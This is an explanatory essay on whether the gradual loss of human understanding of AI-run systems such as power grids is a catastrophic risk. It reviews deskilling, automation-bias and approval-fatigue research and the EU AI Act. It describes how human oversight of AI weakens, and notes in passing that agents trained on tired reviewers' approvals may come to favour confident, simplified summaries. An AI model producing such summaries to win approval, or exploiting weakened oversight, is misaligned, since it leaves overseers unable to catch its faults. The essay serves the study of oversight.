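# Whether the Gradual Loss of Human Understanding of AI-Managed Systems Is a Distinct Catastrophic Risk

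## The claim, its history and the terms it needs

As organisations let AI run complicated systems, the people who used to run them may stop knowing how those systems work. Some writers on AI risk argue that this loss could lead to catastrophe even without a hostile AI or a malicious user. The worry has roots in automation research from decades ago, when psychologists and engineers noticed that a person who only watches a machine becomes worse at taking over from it. The newer and more disputed claim is that the same could happen to whole industries or societies, and that they might not recover.

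In a hypothetical electricity grid, AI chooses the dispatch (which power stations run, and how hard), the maintenance schedule and the protection settings (the thresholds at which equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage). The law requires human managers to approve or reject every change it proposes. For twenty years the proposals have been good. The engineers who once worked out protection settings by hand have retired, and their successors have only ever reviewed the AI's. Then the AI proposes a setting that will cut off a major line at the worst moment of a heatwave. It looks like all the others, and the managers approve it. They still have the legal authority to reject a bad proposal, but they are much less able to recognize one than managers were twenty years earlier.

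### Control, understanding and checking

Formal authority is the recognised right to approve, change or stop a system, whether or not its holder can judge what the system does. Effective control is the ability to notice that a system is going wrong and correct it in time. The grid's managers have kept their formal authority but lost effective control. Lawmakers can grant formal authority much more easily than they can secure effective control. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum essay from July 2026, makes this point about the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The essay argues that a regulation can guarantee someone the chance to intervene, but not that they will still be able to tell whether they should.

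Understanding, in this argument, is the ability to predict what a system will do, find its faults and repair or replace it. It comes in degrees. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a passage reprinted by Weizenbaum's grandchild, the programmer Natalie, that "Understanding something always means understanding it at a certain level." An actuary has probably never studied the foundations of the mathematics the job requires, but still does the job well. Understanding also depends on what a person wants to do. *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), an MIT master's thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, gives the example of an airline reservation system that is clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who try to modify it. A group can hold understanding too. Probably no single engineer has ever understood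 a whole national grid, but the power stayed on because the people who understood the parts could find and talk to one another.

Checking ability, which some papers call verification capacity, is narrower and easier to measure. It is people's ability to detect a specified kind of fault without help from the AI that normally finds it. The definition excludes that help because an engineer who catches nearly every fault with a good AI tool may catch few without it. If the tool itself has gone wrong, only the engineer's unaided detection rate matters.

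Understanding an AI model is also different from understanding the grid, bank or codebase it runs, and neither guarantees the other. Rosenberg's best example is MACSYMA, a large program for solving calculus problems. Most of its users knew nothing about its code, but they knew enough calculus to recognise a wrong answer. Similarly, engineers who know the physics of power flow and have an accurate map of the network can test a proposed setting in a simulator without knowing how the AI chose it. A perfect account of the model's inner workings would be little help to a manager who did not know how much current the line can carry. The argument is mostly about losing knowledge of the grid. Knowledge of the model also matters, especially for predicting what it will do in new conditions, but a society could learn a great deal about the model and still forget how its power system works.

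Writers define "catastrophic" and "existential" risk in different ways. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of harm so widespread that whole countries would struggle to absorb it, such as a months-long power failure across a continent. An existential risk is one whose harm would also be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three outcomes that qualify: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild, and a permanent loss of people's influence over the long-term course of civilisation. By the paper's definitions, a civilisation-wide disaster is not existential if people survive, keep or can regain influence over their future, and can restore enough of what they lost, though not necessarily in the same form.

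### The argument in six premises

Writers tell the story in different ways, and few set out every step. Put as premises, the argument is:

1. AI takes over the running of systems on which people's lives depend, such as power, finance and software.
2. People's checking ability falls, because they no longer do the work that kept it up, or never learn to do it.
3. The systems themselves grow harder to understand.
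4. Checks that do not need understanding, such as automatic cut-offs, backups and independent tests, fail to fill the gap.
5. A serious fault, or a slow drift away from what people want the system to do, goes uncorrected.
6. People cannot reverse the damage.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A country might let AI advise its grid operators but never make decisions. Engineers might keep their ability to check systems through regular practice, as pilots do by flying without the autopilot. AI could leave systems simpler and better documented than it found them. Crude safeguards might be enough, just as a fuse protects a house whose owner knows nothing about electricity. Someone might catch the fault from its early effects, and even after a terrible failure, people might rebuild, as they have before.

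Evidence for one premise does not support the others, a point that Sienicki and Sienicki make about every route from AI to disaster. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming that all the earlier ones were true, would give the whole chain about 26%. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and they probably rise and fall together because the same pressures affect several premises at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes one such pressure: once AI-managed operations set the pace, an organisation needs still more AI to keep up, until people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking a collapse. Such growing dependence would give people less practice at running the systems, make the systems more complicated and make switching anything off more disruptive.

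*Superintelligence Strategy* compares this dependence to our dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. But rich societies have depended on such grids for about a century and have mostly been fine, because thousands of people know how to find and fix faults. Dependence becomes dangerous in the way this argument requires only if that knowledge is lost and nothing adequately replaces it.

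The last premise has to be much stronger to support a claim of existential catastrophe than a claim of catastrophe. For a catastrophe, it is enough that nobody repairs the damage before it kills a great many people or wrecks an economy. Anyone arguing for an existential catastrophe has to explain why the survivors, with textbooks, old equipment and perhaps some retired engineers, could never relearn what their society had forgotten.

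### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The distinction between being able to intervene in a machine's operation and knowing when to do so dates back to at least 1960. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disputed the common assumption that people can always redirect a machine because people built it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine eventually, but argued that their criticism is useless if they understand the machine only long after it has finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

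Wiener's evidence came from games. Programs that learned to play checkers could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. He concluded that such techniques deprive designers and operators of "an effective understanding of many of the stages" by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He compared their position to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position. Operators have the same problem if their off switch works but they don't know when to press it.

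In Wiener's account, people are too slow, but they need not have forgotten anything and could catch up given enough time. Weizenbaum was gloomier about this. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he quoted Wiener's warning and said it had come true in systems such as those that selected bombing targets in Vietnam and ran war games at the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had built these systems over many years by stringing techniques together until they worked. By the time a system came into use, most of its original programmers had left or moved on, and no single person or small team could understand it any longer.

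Weizenbaum concluded from this that officials were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody could safely change those rules, because a large modification to a system that no one understands will probably break it. Programmers could still make small repairs. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a chapter of *Computer Power and Human Reason* (Weizenbaum, 1976), describes how they patch such a system until the visible trouble goes away, and learn only piecemeal, by experiment, how its parts affect one another. Weizenbaum exempted programs that rest on an explicit theory, such as the mathematical software of the day, because a user who doubts a result can check it against the mathematics.

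This is already close to the modern argument that people lose understanding of a system, come to depend on it anyway and then cannot get rid of it. But Weizenbaum offered examples and no measurements, and one of the examples has held up only partly. The 1972 article says that certain large computers had operating systems that no one liked and no one could substantially change or do away with. The industry later replaced many of the operating systems of that period, though IBM's current mainframe system still descends from one of them. Being hard to understand makes a system expensive to replace, but the sixth premise depends on whether it ever makes a system impossible to replace.

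### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained what happens to the person in the control room, which neither Wiener nor Weizenbaum had done in any detail. Her five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about plants in the process industries, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge uses findings from other people's studies, rather than a new experiment, to work out what happens to an operator whose job a computer has mostly taken over.

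Bainbridge began with designers, who may see the operator as unreliable and want to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating problems. They also leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could think how to automate. The two most important are checking that the automatic system is working properly and, when it is not, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

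Taking over requires skill with the controls. Studies have shown that experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore perform like an inexperienced operator, and will find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy adjustment. Something has usually gone wrong by the time anyone needs to take over, so the operator needs more skill than in routine operation.

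Taking over from an automated system also requires two kinds of knowledge. The operator needs a general understanding of how the process behaves in order to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People recall such knowledge well only if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that they build it only by acting and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The operator also needs a sense of what the plant is doing right now. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, but someone who has to take over in an emergency starts without it.

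The loss of skill is delayed because the first people to monitor an automated plant are usually those who used to run it by hand, and they bring their skills with them. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of the early 1980s were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. A plant could therefore look safe for a working generation after automation, and its managers could take the good record as proof that the arrangement works. This remark is the paper's strongest link to the modern argument.

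Watching an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

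The most serious problem would remain even if the operator were perfectly alert. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than a person. It takes more factors into account and works faster than anyone can follow, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is applying its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, human judgement is a poor test of them, which is why Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

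About half of Bainbridge's paper is about remedies. Where stopping a process is simple and cheap, the machinery should stop itself. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its crew needs frequent practice, either flying by hand or in a realistic simulator. Only a reliable automatic response can handle a failure that unfolds within seconds. If engineers cannot provide one and the failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even when that is less efficient. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but trainers can still teach general strategies for solving unfamiliar problems. The paper's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

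Researchers have kept returning to the paper. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to look for where the ironies persisted. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the idea to training and procedures, which treat the variability of human behaviour as a problem to control even though they depend on it to work.

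Bainbridge supplies a mechanism for the second of the six premises and part of the fifth by giving reasons to expect operators to lose their skills and miss faults. She does not say how much skill they lose or how fast, and she does not claim that automation makes plants more dangerous overall. The larger argument also cannot assume two conditions that limited the harm in 1983: engineers at other plants and in universities still understood the process when an operator was stuck, and a failure at one plant did its damage in one place.

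### Enfeeblement

Writers on AI risk extended the worry from the single control room to the whole of society. Many of them call it enfeeblement, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses it for the danger that people will gradually lose the knowledge and know-how they need to maintain their own civilisation as AI takes over more of their work. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) quotes his image of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Russell's sense of the word is the closest to the six premises.

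Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define enfeeblement more broadly, as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI. They argue that if people and institutions get worse at making decisions, they may mismanage hazardous technologies inherited from earlier generations, which would raise the chance of other disasters, including some that have nothing to do with AI. On this view enfeeblement is a risk factor, meaning that it makes other harms more likely or worse but is not a separate route to catastrophe. Critch and Krueger want societies to track attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and similar measures to detect a decline. Those measures could easily miss the loss in the grid example, though, because a country might have excellent numeracy scores and nobody left who can calculate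 a protection setting.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that a society could get there without choosing to. People make many small decisions to delegate, each sensible by itself, and together these decisions may become practically impossible to undo, even after the danger is plain. Similar ideas appear in Paul Christiano's stories of how AI might fail slowly and in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which is more about people losing influence than losing knowledge.

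Others use similar observations to warn of a different kind of harm. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* objects that Russell misidentifies what is most at risk, which it takes to be people's meaningful engagement with the world and with each other. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, calls the slow and irrevocable decline of human autonomy an underappreciated existential risk. A 2023 Scientific American essay, *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, predicts that people who leave their judgements to algorithms will get worse at judging, but says that the species will survive and that the danger is existential only in the philosophical sense that human life becomes poorer. All of these losses could be serious, and they could happen even if every grid, bank and hospital worked perfectly. The six-premise argument, by contrast, requires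 an important system to have a serious fault that somebody would once have caught.

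## How reviewers lose the ability to judge AI work

The argument's second premise is that people get worse at checking work once AI does it. But when one of the grid's managers approves a dangerous setting, lost ability is only one possible reason. The manager may once have known how to spot the fault and forgotten. They may have joined after the AI arrived and never learned. They may have been able to spot it, but trusted the AI and didn't look closely. Or they may have had 300 proposals to review that day.

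All four mistakes leave the same record, a bad proposal with a signature on it, but they need different remedies. Regular practice would help a manager whose skill has faded, but not one who has 300 proposals to review. The mistakes also bear differently on the premise, because a manager who defers to the AI or has too much to read still has the ability to check proposals, and could use it if someone took the AI away and allowed enough time.

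That suggests a way to tell the failures apart. An examiner first gives the manager a small batch of proposals, some with known faults, and plenty of time to review them without the AI. A manager who catches the faults has the skill. The examiner can then test for deference by bringing back the AI's recommendations without the time pressure, or test for overload by bringing back the usual number of proposals without the AI. A manager who misses the faults even in the first test lacks the skill, and only an earlier test result can show whether they ever had it. If there is no earlier result, the examiner can at least compare people who trained with AI against people who trained without it.

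These failures reinforce one another, because overloaded managers have more reason to defer and managers who defer get less practice. The evidence is strongest for deference. Experiments provide decent evidence that relying on AI can stop people from learning. The evidence that it makes experts lose existing skills is weaker and disputed. Almost no one has measured overload among people who review AI's work.

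### Experts who lose a skill

Pilots offer an older comparison, because airlines automated their cockpits decades before hospitals and software companies adopted AI. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning skills remained mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flight, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

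Recognising a failed instrument is a form of checking, so the skills that suffered are the ones that matter most here. But 16 pilots is a small group, and without their earlier scores, nobody can say how much skill each had lost. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a larger simulator study that tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. That fits the idea that skills fade without use, though pilots who fly by hand more often may differ in other ways too. Aviation rules already require some recent practice.

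For AI, the most discussed evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen, which they then used on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

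This figure, the adenoma detection rate, does not quite measure the share of real faults that people find unaided, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The rate would fall without any change in skill if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

The patients did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the result barely changed, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after AI arrived. They could not adjust for factors they had no data on, including how long the doctors spent looking. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, also rose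 from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). If so, the doctors were overloaded and had not lost any skill.

The doctors did not do especially well with the AI either, which is another reason to suspect the patients or the working conditions. In the later period they found an adenoma in 25.3% of AI-assisted examinations, compared with 28.4% of examinations without AI a few months before, though that difference could be due to chance. Across 20 randomised trials, AI had raised the rate by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials may have overstated AI's benefit, because doctors who took part had already become worse at working without it.

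*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objections of other critics, who point out that the doctors did not find significantly fewer adenomas per examination or fewer advanced adenomas, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is a fair point but not a decisive one, because the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43 adenomas per examination, and a doctor who was looking less carefully would probably miss small growths before large ones.

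Even if the AI caused the whole decline, three months is a short time to forget a skill these doctors had practised for an average of 27.6 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the tool. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found less when they expected AI support. Less focused doctors would still miss adenomas, but they could probably regain their focus faster than a forgotten skill.

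A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, as a convenient substitute for the adenoma rate.

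| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. They also seemed to do better afterwards, but that gain disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Three of the six experienced doctors did worse after the AI than before it, and the other three did better.

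Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the tool is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, since the AI had not helped them. The trial was also too small to rule out a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in examinations without AI, but over three years doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

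If the effect is real but temporary, that supports the claim that people could eventually recover from a failure. It is less reassuring about the failure itself, because the grid's managers would have to take over on the day the AI went wrong, when they were still used to having it.

### Newcomers who never learn

Every doctor in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived, but the successors of the grid's engineers would lack that earlier training. Bainbridge worried for the same reason about the generation after the one that had run the plant by hand.

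In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 software developers to complete a task using an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code) and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, an AI company. The AI group finished the roughly 25-minute task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

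The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to checking someone else's work. The developers without AI had run into more errors, and the technology news site The Decoder suggests that dealing with them helped those developers understand the library. If that is right, developers whose assistant prevents mistakes also lose some of their best chances to learn.

Developers who handed the whole task to the AI scored lowest on the quiz, while those who used it but stayed engaged with the code did better. But developers chose how to use the AI, so the keener learners may have asked better questions. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that random assignment supports a causal claim only about the average difference between the randomly assigned groups. One quiz after one short task is also weak evidence of what a developer would know after a year on the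 job.

AI can also help people learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several trials, including one in which Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant while they studied, then tested everyone without it. Access to the assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The trial's own report, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), puts the gain from the study session at about one standard deviation, so the assistant increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. The report also notes that students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which makes the assistant's immediate effect harder to interpret.

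The gains in that trial went mainly to participants who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. Liu and colleagues found a similar split in trials with 1,222 participants, but their average result was negative. AI improved people's performance while they had it and left them about 0.42 standard deviations worse without it. Most of the harm was among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

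An experiment with logic puzzles adds weak support for this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who never had AI improved most, those with expensive AI help improved less, and those with cheap AI help improved least. The difference between the cheap-help and no-AI groups would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, though the study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists. Research on calculators also offers some reassurance. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. They hypothesize that generative AI may have a different effect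 because it can compose an entire answer, while a calculator does only the arithmetic.

Newcomers can use AI and still learn to check its work. A trainee who asks AI why a protection setting is safe may learn more than one who has only a textbook. The worry is that workplaces usually reward trainees for the finished setting rather than for understanding it, and the trials suggest that people who ask only for finished answers learn least.

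### Capable people who defer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and to miss what it fails to flag. Testing for it requires knowing what people would have done without the machine.

In the first experiment in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with an explanation.

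People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, so these averages understate its influence when they did. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed its advice about 80% of the time.

Because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the groups at random, a difference in skill is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between working alone and having a faulty chatbot. Many people with the faulty chatbot could have solved the puzzle but did not. The chatbot group also reported higher overall confidence, 77% against 65% for people working alone, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

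Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people stop working out an answer and adopt the machine's as their own. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, it persisted under time pressure and when participants were both paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, and people who scored higher on a test of fluid intelligence were less likely to.

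Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a machine can be sensible. Even in their experiment, where the chatbot was wrong about half the time, people who had it averaged about 51% accuracy across both kinds of puzzle, slightly better than people working alone. A company that tracked only average accuracy would conclude that the chatbot was helping and miss that its staff had become worse at catching the chatbot's mistakes.

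The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in some ways. The participants were not professionals checking work in their own field, little was at stake, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give unaided. An engineer who knows that a bad setting could black out a city might check more carefully. But Gan and Gan cite earlier research on automation bias which found that experts show it too, and that neither training nor instructions had prevented it.

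Reviewers' confidence does not establish whether they can still check AI work. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over six months, during which the share using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. In each survey, participants attempted four maths problems, and those who used ChatGPT said whether they thought the answer was right and whether they could prove it. The paper reports declining confidence in people's ability to verify difficult answers, at 68.1% in the third wave. On the hardest problem, the share of participants who believed their answer was right exceeded the share who were right by 34.6 percentage points.

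Those figures do not show that anyone's checking ability fell. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, who were not all the same people, and there was no comparison group without AI. The drop in accuracy from 95.2% to 47.8% compares the easiest problems with the hardest, not the first wave with the last. The study also did not test whether participants could find an error in a faulty solution, a limitation Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who loses confidence in their checking may have become worse at it or more realistic about how hard it is.

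### Reviewers with too much to approve

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, choosing tools and taking actions like editing files or making payments, and often stops to ask its user for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that relying on users in this way weakens their ability to judge the agent's work.

To judge an agent's request for approval properly, the user has to remember the agent's plan, know what it has already done and foresee what might go wrong, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After enough harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue". Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The problem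 is worse when several agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can saturate faster than people can intervene.

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve out of habit stop practising their judgement, so it gets worse. The agents may also change, because developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate them. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified summaries over ones that would make a reviewer stop and think.

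Mitchell and colleagues' account is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence about agents comes from interviews and developers' accounts of their own experience. The paper gives no estimate of how many more faults a reviewer misses with 100 requests a day than with ten. It also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Its reply is that people using a search engine judge the pages it returns, whereas people using an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a complicated plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to think it impossible.

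Two of their proposed remedies would make reviewers think before they approve. A reviewer could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. At high-stakes moments, the software could also ask the reviewer what assumption the approval rests on, or what evidence would change their mind.

Having reviewers record a decision before they see the agent's recommendation reduces deference better than requiring written reasons, because they cannot defer to a recommendation they have not seen. It also gives them some unaided practice and leaves a record of how they would have decided alone. Written reasons are easier to fake, since a busy reviewer can paste in the agent's explanation. Neither remedy would be enough for a reviewer who had never learned the work, and both take time that an overloaded reviewer does not have.

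Mitchell and colleagues therefore combine them with ways to reduce the load. Agents could act without approval within fixed limits, present related actions together, and leave routine properties for software to check. Employers could move staff between tasks, enforce breaks, and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. Some users may resist, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI.

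### What the law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that build high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, so the Act could well cover the hypothetical grid. Article 14 requires builders to design these systems so that overseers can monitor for anomalies, interpret the output, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

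The Act, as adopted in 2024, starts most of these duties on 2 August 2026, or on 2 August 2027 for AI in certain products already subject to EU safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so organisations cannot safely rely on the original dates.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how organisations should maintain their reviewers' competence once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that competence for periods when the AI is unavailable. The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias also looks weak if instructions do not prevent the bias.

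Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

Ben Green had already criticised this approach to regulation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. Green argues that these policies can make matters worse by giving a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability when an algorithm does harm. The survey covers policies and existing research but does not measure how many errors reviewers caught under each policy, so some policies may have worked better than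 Green's conclusion suggests.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. Before anyone relied on the grid managers' approval, the operator would have to test whether the managers catch bad settings. It would also have to repeat the test as new managers took over.

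## Why a careful organisation may let its checking ability decline

Even if the grid's operator runs those tests every year and takes the results seriously, it might still let its managers' skill decline, without anyone being lazy or complacent. Practice costs money, and a good automated checker makes skill less useful on most days.

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this decision. The organisation in their model has to catch a particular kind of error, such as a dangerous protection setting. It has an automated checker, which sometimes stops working, and staff whose skill fades without training or practice. Practice means doing some of the routine work by hand, which is slower than leaving it to AI. The organisation knows all this in advance and bears the full cost of every error it misses. It chooses the amount of training and practice that minimises its total expected cost.

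### How a better checker makes skill less valuable

The staff and the checker both supply evidence about whether a proposal contains the error, and Gan and Gan add the two together. In their units, the chance of missing an error is

P(miss) = Φ(1.645 − √(0.25 + K + G))

K is the staff's skill and G is the strength of the checker, which falls to zero when the checker stops working. The 0.25 is what people can notice without special training. Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution (the bell curve). The 1.645 comes from assuming that staff wrongly reject 5% of good proposals. Without some limit on false alarms, staff could catch every error by rejecting everything.

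The more evidence the checker supplies, the less difference extra skill makes. Under the formula, raising K from 1 to 2 increases detection by about 14 percentage points when the checker is down and by about 9 points with the weakest of the three checkers that Gan and Gan consider. With the strongest, the increase is only about 0.2 points, because that checker already catches almost everything.

In symbols, the condition behind this result is

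∂²m/∂K∂G > 0

where m is the chance of a miss while the checker is working. Extra skill lowers m, and the condition means that it lowers m by less as the checker improves. Gan and Gan prove that when this holds, a better checker never leads the organisation to invest more in skill. If the organisation was investing anything, it now invests less.

The condition can fail if the limit on false alarms is very strict. Staff who are allowed to wrongly reject only 1% of good proposals need strong evidence to reject anything, so a little evidence from their own skill or from the checker may be nearly useless without the other. Skill and the checker then make each other more valuable. But this can happen only when the limit is below about 2.3% and the staff and checker together catch fewer than half of the errors, so it does not apply to a good checker.

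A bigger doubt is whether the evidence from people and checkers simply adds up. If a checker flagged an odd pattern of currents and only an expert could tell whether it was dangerous, a better checker might make experts more valuable. If skill were useful only when the checker was down, a more accurate checker would not reduce the value of skill, but one that broke down less often would. Gan and Gan do not test which of these descriptions fits any real workplace.

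### What happens when the checker fails

To show how large the effect could be, Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the strength of their checkers. In the simulation, staff lose 15% of their skill each period without practice or training, and the checkers are down a fifth of the time, usually in long interruptions. All the figures in the table come from this simulation, and Gan and Gan chose its inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from real organisations.

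| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

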